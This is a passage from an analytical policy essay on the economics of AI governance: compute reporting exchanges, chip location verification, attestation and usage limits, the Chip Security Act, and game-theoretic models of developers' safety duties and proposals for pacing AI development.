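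Tax reports also have an advantage over compute reports because banks report on their customers, while AI developers report on themselves. Cloud companies could report their customers' large training runs, but some of the largest developers own their data centres.

### Secrets and false figures

AI laboratories usually keep their training compute secret because a rival that knows how much compute a model took, and how well it performs, can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that disclosure had a competitive downside but said the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

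The risk of leaks grows with the number of states that hold a report. If each state has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten states will leak it is nearly 10%. This added risk offsets some of the network effect of a larger membership. The tax exchange reduces the risk by requiring countries to protect data properly before they can receive any.

False reports are a more serious problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them or to find unreported training runs. A state in an exchange could receive honest reports while sending falsely low figures for its own developers. Wide membership would then be weak evidence of compliance.

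Better auditing could give each state more reason to believe the others' reports, but it would also raise the cost of taking part. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to research and to serving customers. They accept that companies could cheat under the basic version of the scheme, but argue that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators verify similar figures. Chips that record their own use might eventually provide stronger evidence.

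### What if compute stops indicating capability?

Anthropic's announcement raises a problem for anyone who relies on compute thresholds. McCandlish said that some models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations had advanced the frontier of AI capability, largely because of better algorithms. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation.

A fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Developers can also improve results by letting a model do more computing while it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on this computing.

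Governments disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a US threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objects that leading models use about 100 times more and that the threshold would burden smaller developers. In Europe, where 10²⁵ is already the legal threshold, France and Germany have pressed for a higher one to help local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed it.

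Compute is still useful as a first screen because developers can estimate it before a model exists, when nobody can test what the model will do. Nesov suggests that Anthropic's most capable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, so very large training runs may still deserve the closest attention. But an exchange of compute reports becomes less valuable to every member as the number of dangerous models below the reporting threshold grows. This lowers *b* while the cost of the exchange stays the same, so the tipping point rises and states that once had good reason to join may no longer have one.

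## Security features built into AI chips

Chips that revealed or restricted their own use could give regulators stronger evidence than developers' own compute reports do. Most of the proposals involve one of three features, and people often discuss them together although their economics are very different:

| Feature | What it does | Status in December 2026 | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
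| **Location verification** | Shows roughly where a chip is | Available as software for some Nvidia chips | The exporting state |
| **Attestation** | Produces a signed statement of what a chip is or what it is running | In shipping products | Customers who rent computers, and perhaps states |
| **Usage limits** | Stop a chip from doing certain kinds of work | Mostly proposals and early prototypes | States worried about what others do with their chips |

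The adopters are firms that buy and operate AI chips, until the discussion turns to international agreements, where they are states.

### Location verification

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the controls. Location verification is meant to reveal when a chip has left the country it was sold to. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. For example, if a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km, so it can't be in mainland China.

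Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has built software that works on this principle. An Nvidia official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* compared the software's precision to that of other Internet-based services. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of a city's data centres it is in.

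A buyer such as a cloud company gets very little from location verification. It already knows where its chips are, and it gains nothing when other companies prove where theirs are. When Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available in May 2026, it advertised the software mainly as a way to find faults, save power and check chips for tampering.

A buyer may still accept location verification in return for easier access to chips. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), a bill that would require such checks, suggests that they could allow larger and faster shipments to America's partners. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without them officials must choose between restricting exports broadly and tolerating smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin,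 2026) quotes a sales executive at a hardware company with customers in Malaysia, who calls the new American rules "another hurdle" but says his company will adopt the software if that helps it get approval.

If officials approve companies one by one, the reward is part of *a*, the value of adopting alone, and it doesn't grow as others adopt. If they relaxed the rules for all of Malaysia once smuggling there had fallen, companies that hadn't verified anything would benefit as much as those that had. In the model, *b* and *d* would then be equal, and each company would prefer to leave verification to the others.

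Fleet Intelligence does have one feature with a probable network effect. Nvidia collects anonymous data on faults from all users and plans to use it to predict failures. If a fault affects one chip in 100,000 each year, a company with 1,000 chips would see it about once a century, while a pool of a million chips would produce ten cases a year. The predictions should improve as more companies join. But they don't depend on knowing which country a chip is in, so this network effect would spread location verification only if Nvidia refused to provide the predictions without it.

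### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. By July, it was one of three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed. The Act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

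The Chip Security Act may not put anything new into chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location check based on signals from the chip or a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises. Exporters would have to tell the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The department would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version proposed for the House defence bill in June, begins with a study of possible mechanisms, and the final text could differ from both versions.

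The official cost estimate is low. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the government to spend about $12 million over the first several years, and the cost to American companies to stay below the threshold at which Congress treats a mandate as expensive, just over $200 million a year. If exporters shipped two million of the chips each year, $200 million would come to $100 a chip, while leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. However, the threshold applies only to costs within the United States, so it leaves out what inspections, software and delays would cost foreign buyers. The estimate also covers a bill that lets officials choose a cheap mechanism.

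Opponents are more worried about feasibility and security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in American chips, including those that allies use. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not put this in writing or confirm it when asked. Still, within three weeks it had announced that it would require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes infeasibility a weak objection, at least for software checks on recent chips.

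### How one supplier can spread a feature to every buyer

In December 2025, Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence software as optional. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date. The software's records would help customers pass Commerce Department audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, also from November, describes a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

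If every neocloud outside the United States installs the software next year, it will be because Nvidia, their supplier, insists. Each company would install it even if it were Nvidia's only customer, so no network effect is needed to explain the adoption, even though a graph of it will look like that of a standard that has passed its tipping point.

Suppose that an Nvidia chip is worth 100 to a buyer, the best alternative is worth 70, and both have the same price. The buyer will accept any feature that reduces the Nvidia chip's value by less than 30, however many other buyers have accepted it. If the alternative improved to 98, the buyer would accept a reduction of less than 2. A supplier can therefore spread a feature quickly, but only while buyers have no better alternative. Another chip bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines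 to China. If it slowed the development of rival chips, it would make it easier to impose features through American chips.

We can distinguish this kind of adoption from a network effect by looking at what buyers do when they have a choice. Fleet Intelligence is free, and after about six months of general availability it covered just over 100,000 chips. Nvidia's own cloud service uses several hundred thousand. Voluntary demand was therefore modest, although the software was still new and some customers may have had their own monitoring tools.

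If a network effect drives adoption, it should speed up as the number of users grows. A dominant supplier should instead cause a jump when it changes its terms, and only among the companies those terms cover. Nvidia has not included American neoclouds in the requirement, so if they install the software much less often than foreign ones, that would be good evidence that the supplier is responsible.

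### Attestation

Attestation gives someone who can't inspect a chip a reason to believe what its owner tells them about it. In Fleet Intelligence, it works like this:

1. A program on the computer collects measurements of the chip's built-in software and settings.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a digital certificate that can be traced back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends them to Nvidia's verification service.
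4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the software, and returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia runs these checks daily or on request for its two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Intel offers a separate service that can also verify the older H100.

Unlike location verification, attestation has customers who want it for themselves. For example, a hospital that analyses patient records on a rented computer can keep the records encrypted until the computer proves that it is running in a protected mode, which prevents even the cloud company from reading them. An AI developer can protect a valuable model on rented machines in the same way. Neither needs any other customer to use attestation, so this benefit too is part of *a*. For customers with sensitive data, it may well exceed the cost.

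More users could still make attestation more valuable in three ways. First, they can share software. Nvidia has published the code of the program that collects the measurements, so one company's improvements can reach the others. Second, more customers can split the cost of a verification service, much of which is fixed. If a service costs $5 million a year to run, 50 customers would each pay $100,000, while 5,000 would each pay $1,000. Third, a larger market can support services that check several makers' chips, so customers don't have to build a separate connection to each maker. Intel's service is an early example. These are indirect network effects, and an outsider gets little from them.

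Trust in the scheme is harder to predict. A widely used scheme attracts more experts who look for faults, and its operator has more to lose if someone catches it giving false results. But it also attracts more attackers, and a single fault can affect every user at once. Trust probably depends less on the number of users than on whether anyone other than the manufacturer can check the results. If all customers rely on Nvidia's word, adding more of them gives the next customer little more evidence that Nvidia is honest.

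Attestation therefore seems to have a modest network effect. It will probably be strongest when customers can insist on attestation without giving up much choice of supplier. A hospital that requires it has few options if only two of ten cloud companies offer it, but if nine do, the hospital can still compare prices, and the tenth company will be under pressure to offer it too.

The safety benefit is less certain, because a customer such as a hospital wants proof that nobody else can see its work, while a government enforcing a limit on training wants to know what the work is. Commercial demand could spread the secure keys and measured software that both uses need, which would make a government scheme cheaper. But it gives nobody a reason to add a statement such as "this chip has not taken part in a large training run".

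### Usage limits

A usage limit would go further and stop the chip from doing certain things, such as running without a current licence or joining a very large cluster. Simple versions have existed for years. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming chips that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, so that miners would leave them for gamers. Researchers propose much more ambitious limits for AI governance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), which puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that all parties trust. The paper estimates that a version for verifying location would take one or two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. A version that enforced rules on training would presumably take longer.

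Nvidia opposes letting anyone switch off its chips remotely. It says they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia also has a commercial motive, since foreign customers would be reluctant to buy chips that the US government could disable, but that doesn't affect whether the security argument is sound.

For a buyer acting alone, a usage limit is almost entirely a compliance cost. The buyer gives up some freedom and risks having the chip stop working at a bad moment, while everyone shares the benefit of preventing dangerous uses. Wider adoption doesn't make the limit more attractive to the buyer and may make it less so, because whoever controls the limit gains more power over the world's computers with every chip that has it. A dominant supplier could impose a mild limit, but buyers might find that the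 drawbacks of a severe one outweigh the advantage of its chips.

### China's questions about the H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows that merely proposing a tracking feature can quickly damage trust. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. The United States blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. On 31 July, China's Internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had backdoors, citing calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. The Decoder reports that software experts consider it possible to verify a chip's location without compromising its security.

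The regulator did not publish any evidence of a backdoor, and China may have had other motives. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare encourages that. It may also have wanted to discourage Congress from passing the Chip Security Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China still opposed the bill when it moved towards the defence package in July 2026. The questioning is therefore only weak evidence of what Chinese officials believed about the H20. It is better evidence that a mandatory feature might cost Nvidia sales, since a government can cite the feature to discourage purchases whether or not it is dangerous.

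### Proving restraint to other states

The same features might have a network effect among states under an international agreement. If two rivals agree to limit training, each can use the features to prove that it is keeping to the limit. The proof is useful only if the other state trusts the features, and each state wants proof in return. A feature that no state would adopt alone could therefore become worthwhile once others have it.

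Suppose that proof of the other's restraint is worth 10 to each state, and that adopting the feature costs 6, including the risk of revealing secrets. Each state shows its proof only to a state that provides its own. State A's payoff comes first:

| | State B adopts | State B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **State A adopts** | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| **State A does not adopt** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, in which each state wants to adopt only if the other does. But if State B could see State A's proof without giving any, it would get 10 by staying out and 4 by adopting, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The network effect therefore depends on withholding proof from states that offer none. A signed statement from a chip is easier to withhold than a published report, though a state eager to reassure its rival may not want to withhold its proof.

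The argument also assumes that states have agreed to a limit, because otherwise State A has no compliance to prove. Supporters can reply that rivals won't sign a limit they can't verify, so the technology has to come first. This is a good reason for governments to fund research on the features, but not for a chip buyer to adopt them early.

Distrust of foreign-made chips is a bigger obstacle. A state that uses a rival's chip has to trust that it won't spy on its user or stop working, which was the issue in the H20 dispute. Attestation also requires the state receiving the proof to trust that the chip won't falsify it to benefit the country that made the chip. If the United States used attestation to prove its restraint to China, the chips would be American and their signatures would rest on certificates from an American company, so China would have little reason to trust them. *Verifying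 International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that on-chip verification has severe, unsolved security problems, and suggests that disclosing chip designs in detail and inspecting the hardware might help with some of them. A secure processor designed and inspected by engineers from both countries would be more convincing than either country's own product, but both would have to reveal a lot to build one.

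A further difficulty is that existing chips lack the feature. Suppose that a state has two million of these AI chips and buys a million with the feature each year. If it keeps the old ones, they will still make up half of its chips after two years. They would be enough for 200 clusters of 10,000, each able to train the example model from the discussion of compute reports in three weeks. Inspectors could therefore learn little about the state's total activity from the new chips unless they could also find and monitor the old ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that before relying on chips that only run approved work, states would have to track down chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, largely by non-technical means and satellite images. It also warns that millions of chips might have to be replaced if their security features were flawed. At $30,000 each, replacing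 two million would cost $60 billion, so the official estimate for the Chip Security Act is a poor guide to the cost of a treaty.

These two obstacles reinforce each other. As a rough approximation, suppose the value of proof is 10 times the share of chips with the feature times the other state's confidence in it. With half of the chips covered and 80% confidence, proof is worth 4, less than the cost of 6. At 80% confidence, the feature would break even once 75% of chips had it, which would take six years of purchases. At 50% confidence, it would not be worthwhile even if every chip had it.

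American and Chinese supply chains are also separating. China makes its own AI chips, and a feature built into Nvidia's chips can't verify how the Chinese ones are used. The defence package would separate the supply chains further, because another of its bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The package could therefore spread location verification to America's trading partners while reducing the number of chips in China that have it.

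Two states with separate chip supply chains could still offer each other proof. Each could put a feature in its own chips, and neither would have to run its most sensitive work on the other's hardware. But they would have to agree on what the chips should prove and let each other's experts examine the designs. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders would put little pressure on either state.

Finally, chip features must offer something that states can't get more cheaply in other ways, such as inspections, power measurements or monitoring a data centre's network connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that observing chips from the outside is less precise and leaves more room for evasion. If states combined several methods, though, chip features would only have to fill the remaining gaps, so they would add less value than assumed in the example.

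A network effect is therefore possible among states, but the network would be small because, as with compute reports, only a few states' participation matters much. America's allies could go first because most already trust American chips, but they also have the least need for proof of American restraint.

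## Safety duties whose benefits go to everyone

An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model makes its rivals safer whether or not they hold back theirs, so it can't trade that safety for their restraint. The same is largely true of stopping training at a danger threshold, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from thieves, and paying for safeguards. Developers can adopt these duties themselves, or a government can impose them by law. By contrast, a state that builds a verification feature into its chips can offer a rival proof of restraint in return for the same.

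The usual argument that such duties have no network effect is that the adopter bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, a lower chance of disaster. As with the lake filter, *b* and *d* are therefore equal, so the incentive to adopt doesn't rise as others adopt.

Both premises need some qualification, because each duty also brings the adopter a private benefit:

| Duty | What the adopter pays | What it may gain even if nobody else adopts |
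|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Lost sales and part of its lead | Fewer embarrassing failures |
| Stopping training at a danger threshold | A stronger model | Very little |
| Protecting weights | Security staff and slower research | Its trade secrets stay secret |
| Paying for safeguards | Computing power, and some frustrated customers | Fewer lawsuits |

These gains are part of *a*, the value of adopting alone. They explain why every serious developer has some security and safeguards, but they don't grow as others adopt.

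Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the private gains are larger than they look. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and competitors then copy those practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

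Safety practices probably attract recruits best when they are cheap and visible. As with a certificate, a practice stops attracting recruits once every laboratory has it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

### What the duties cost

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what all four duties would cost a leading developer. Existing figures each cover a single measure, and most come from people with a stake in the answer.

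The compliance costs of safeguards are the easiest to measure. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested a system that screens questions and answers for help with dangerous weapons. The system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made the model refuse a further 0.38% of ordinary requests. In early 2026 the company described a version that would add only about 1% to the computing. Anthropic benefits from showing that safety is affordable, and the figures leave out the cost of developing the system. But the improvement suggests that the cost of running safeguards can fall quickly.

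The cost of security against theft is harder to estimate, because the strongest protection requires research that nobody has done. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights set out five levels of security and concluded that the highest, meant to withstand the most capable states, was not yet achievable.

The evidence on delays consists mainly of developers' own decisions. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but gives no total. OpenAI said that it paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure either. Both companies want credit for restraint, so they have reason to stress the sacrifice. Investors seemed untroubled by Anthropic's announcement,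 as its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because the shares had recently fallen and investors may have hoped that a law would soon slow its rivals too.

A broader slowdown would require companies to give up much more. Dean and Larsen, who support pacing, describe a hypothetical company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and then uses 51% to serve customers. Such a company might earn more in the short run while giving up future progress.

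Cost estimates for whole laws depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the European Commission's own cost study, objected that the estimate treated the worst case, a firm starting with no suitable procedures, as typical. Neither side estimated what it would cost a leading developer to stop training a model.

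An unenforced promise to bear such costs may not be kept. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research had never received it.

### When one developer's disaster hits everyone

Shared risk can make one developer's precautions worth more when others take theirs. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows this with the example of airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The more likely that is, the less its own screening is worth, because keeping one bomb off an aircraft doesn't save it if another bomb destroys it anyway.

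Suppose that each of two AI developers has a 20% chance of causing a disaster unless it pays for safeguards, and that a disaster at either costs both of them 100. The table gives Developer A's payoff at two different prices:

| Who pays for safeguards | Safeguards cost 18 | Safeguards cost 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −18 | −25 |
| Only A | −38 | −45 |
| Only B | −20 | −20 |
| Neither | −36 | −36 |

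Safeguards save A an expected 20 if B has them too, but only 16 if B doesn't, because B might cause a disaster anyway. If safeguards are priced at 18, A does best by doing whatever B does, so this is a coordination game. At 25, A is better off without safeguards whatever B does, even though each would get −25 if both had them and −36 if neither did, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

This is a network effect, and unlike those of the agent protocols, it comes from the safety content itself. Its strength depends on how likely developers think a disaster is. If the chance were 1% instead of 20%, safeguards would save A 1 if B had them and 0.99 if B didn't. The developers would then face a coordination game only if the price of safeguards were between 0.99 and 1, and a prisoner's dilemma if it were between 1 and 1.99.

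The effect grows with the number of developers and with the risk at each. With ten developers and a 20% risk at each, safeguards save a developer 20 if the other nine have them and 2.7 if none do. With a 1% risk at each, the savings are 1 and 0.91. Someone who thinks AI is likely to end in disaster should therefore expect a stronger effect than someone who thinks the danger is real but remote.

A government has more reason to act alone, as it did when the two factories were in different countries. If the same disaster would cost a country 1,000, safeguards against a 20% risk would save it at least 160 on average. Requiring them at a cost of 25 would therefore be worthwhile whatever the other country did.

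### The lowest section of the sea wall

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined an island whose residents each build a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than everyone else. Protecting model weights may be similar, since a thief who wants a powerful model needs only one copy. If two laboratories have equally capable models, securing only one model does little to stop a thief from getting the technology.

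Suppose that keeping these models from thieves is worth 8 to each laboratory and that proper security costs 5. The table compares the sea wall with a case like the lake, in which each laboratory's security adds 4 to everyone's payoff regardless of what the other does. The payoffs are again A's:

| Who protects its weights | Like the sea wall | Like the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | −5 | −1 |
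| Only B | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The cost is the same in both columns, as is the benefit when both laboratories join, but the sea wall is a coordination game and the lake is a prisoner's dilemma.

However, a weakest-link duty is hard to sustain in a large group. If each of nine other laboratories has a 90% chance of protecting its weights properly, the chance that all nine do is only 39%. The tenth laboratory's expected benefit from security is then 3.1, less than the cost of 5. The duty would also lose this benefit if someone published the weights of an equally capable model. A laboratory would still want to protect its trade secrets, but it might choose a cheaper level of security for that.

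Safety research is closer to what Hirshleifer called "best-shot", where only the greatest contribution counts. Once one laboratory publishes a good way to monitor models, the others can use it without doing the research themselves. The more research other laboratories do, the less reason each one has to pay for its own, which is the opposite of a network effect.

### Racing against cautious rivals

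Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developers can cooperate on safety, even though competition can lead them to spend too little on it. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another to cooperate and expect to gain a lot if everyone does and lose a lot if nobody does. It is also more likely when they would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by exploiting a cautious rival.

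The gain from exploiting a cautious rival is often the main obstacle to caution. If a rival slows down, a developer can slow down too without falling behind, so it loses less by being cautious. But the developer could also win the race outright by not slowing down.

Suppose that two developers compete for a prize of 100, and that caution costs 5. A reckless developer always beats a cautious one, while two of the same kind have equal chances. The danger is that a reckless winner causes a disaster, loses the prize and suffers a further loss of 100. To keep this separate from shared risk, the disaster harms only the winner. A's payoffs are:

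| Who is cautious | 20% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 45 |
| Only A | −5 | −5 |
| Only B | 60 | 20 |
| Neither | 30 | 10 |

If the danger is 20%, B's caution raises A's adoption incentive from −35 to −15. A still does better by racing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, B's caution raises the incentive from −15 to 25, and the developers are in a coordination game. With no danger, the incentive would be −55 whether or not B was cautious, because B's caution would increase A's gain from racing alone by exactly as much as it reduced A's loss from being cautious.

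Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, find the same pattern in a more detailed model. Only recklessness is stable when the risk is low, only caution is stable when it is high, and either can persist in between. Developers act on the risk they believe in, so a developer that thinks its rivals are exaggerating the danger may face a prisoner's dilemma while those rivals face a coordination game.

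The more competitors a developer has, the more tempting it is to abandon caution. If ten developers are all cautious, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 5. A developer that becomes reckless can expect 20, even with a 40% chance of disaster. Caution among ten developers is stable only if the chance of disaster exceeds 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for two. If there is no danger, the adoption incentive falls as others become cautious, from −15 when the other nine are all reckless to −95 when none are. The firms Farrell and Klemperer describe face a similar temptation when their competitors cut output to raise prices.

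All this assumes that the winner takes everything. If coming second is still valuable, developers lose less by being cautious and gain less by being reckless, so caution is easier to sustain. Developers who expect one laboratory to gain a decisive lead by automating its own research have the most reason both to fear the race and to try to win it.

Inspection can change developers' incentives without catching every offender. In the example with two developers and a 20% chance of disaster, suppose an inspector removes 30% of reckless developers from the race. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 42 instead of 60, which is less than the 45 from caution, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. If the inspector removes 35%, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

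Inspectors also need good incentives. Bova and colleagues consider a system in which governments pay private regulators to watch AI companies. If regulators earn money only by catching offenders, they have little reason to invest in better methods once companies start behaving well. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

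### Three proposals for pacing AI

In 2026 leading developers began to say publicly that they might need to slow down together. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July, Amodei published a plan for legislation in November, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's capabilities the same day.

| | Employees' letter | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's limits |
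|---|---|---|---|
| **Main request** | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | A law covering risk assessment, testing, evaluators inside laboratories, a waiting period and pacing | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which loosen as safeguards improve |
| **Who would enforce it** | Not settled, but the letter asks for US government support | The US government | Not stated |
| **What the company has done alone** | – | A 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks | A pause in September |

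The letter wants Washington to back research, shared between countries, on how AI development could be slowed and how a slowdown could be governed, but it does not ask for an immediate slowdown (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Senior executives were among those who signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and said that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Supporting such research costs a company little, so the signatures show concern rather than willingness to pay for a slowdown.

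Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The wait is meant to prevent runaway "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better models faster and faster. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before any law requires one.

Competition may explain the difference between the 14-day and 90-day waits. Suppose laboratories normally build a new model every 180 days and the wait delays the whole cycle. In 720 days, a laboratory with no wait builds four models, one with a 14-day wait builds 3.7, and one with a 90-day wait builds 2.7. A laboratory could therefore tolerate waiting 14 days alone, but waiting 90 days alone would leave it more than a generation behind. These figures overstate the loss, since staff and older models can keep working during the wait. If every laboratory waited 90 days, none would fall behind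 the others.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman want to restrain the AI race without ending it, because they say competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

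Critics attack the proposals from both sides. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over far more revenue than a small one, and a rule that slows everyone equally helps whichever company is already ahead.

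As with OpenAI's call for a stricter California law, though, the request alone can't show whether a company wants to burden its rivals or escape a prisoner's dilemma. The details of the request could show this. A company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would favour paperwork for everyone. One worried about a race would favour rules that apply only to the most capable models, and would accept rules that cost it more than they cost others.

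Mowshowitz objects that the plan is too weak, and that Anthropic's strategy speeds up the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible. He agrees with Amodei that AI companies should remain liable for the harm they cause, but thinks liability can't ensure safety on its own. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if no other company adopts the same safety standards. But it is much less effective against a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage, or that left nobody to sue.

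### Does "we will if others do" show a coordination game?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. The letter's signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone. But nobody wants to go first in a coordination game either.

A developer's offer to slow down if others do is therefore ambiguous. In a coordination game, the developer will keep its word as long as others keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers everyone slowing down to nobody doing so, but its first choice is to keep racing while the others slow down, so it can sincerely support a law that binds everyone and still break a voluntary agreement.

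The best test of whether developers face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma is whether one would slow down if all its rivals already had and nobody could see what it did. This can't be observed directly, but the enforcement a developer asks for offers a clue. In a coordination game, a developer needs to know that others have joined but doesn't need penalties. Amodei wants legislation, which suggests that he doubts a convention would be enough. OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be, which would matter little in a coordination game but would omit the most important part of an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma.

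The safety steps that Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken unilaterally show that some caution is worthwhile even if rivals don't reciprocate, perhaps because of the private gains or because the companies care about more than profit. But those steps don't show that either company would accept a much longer delay if its rivals did the same.

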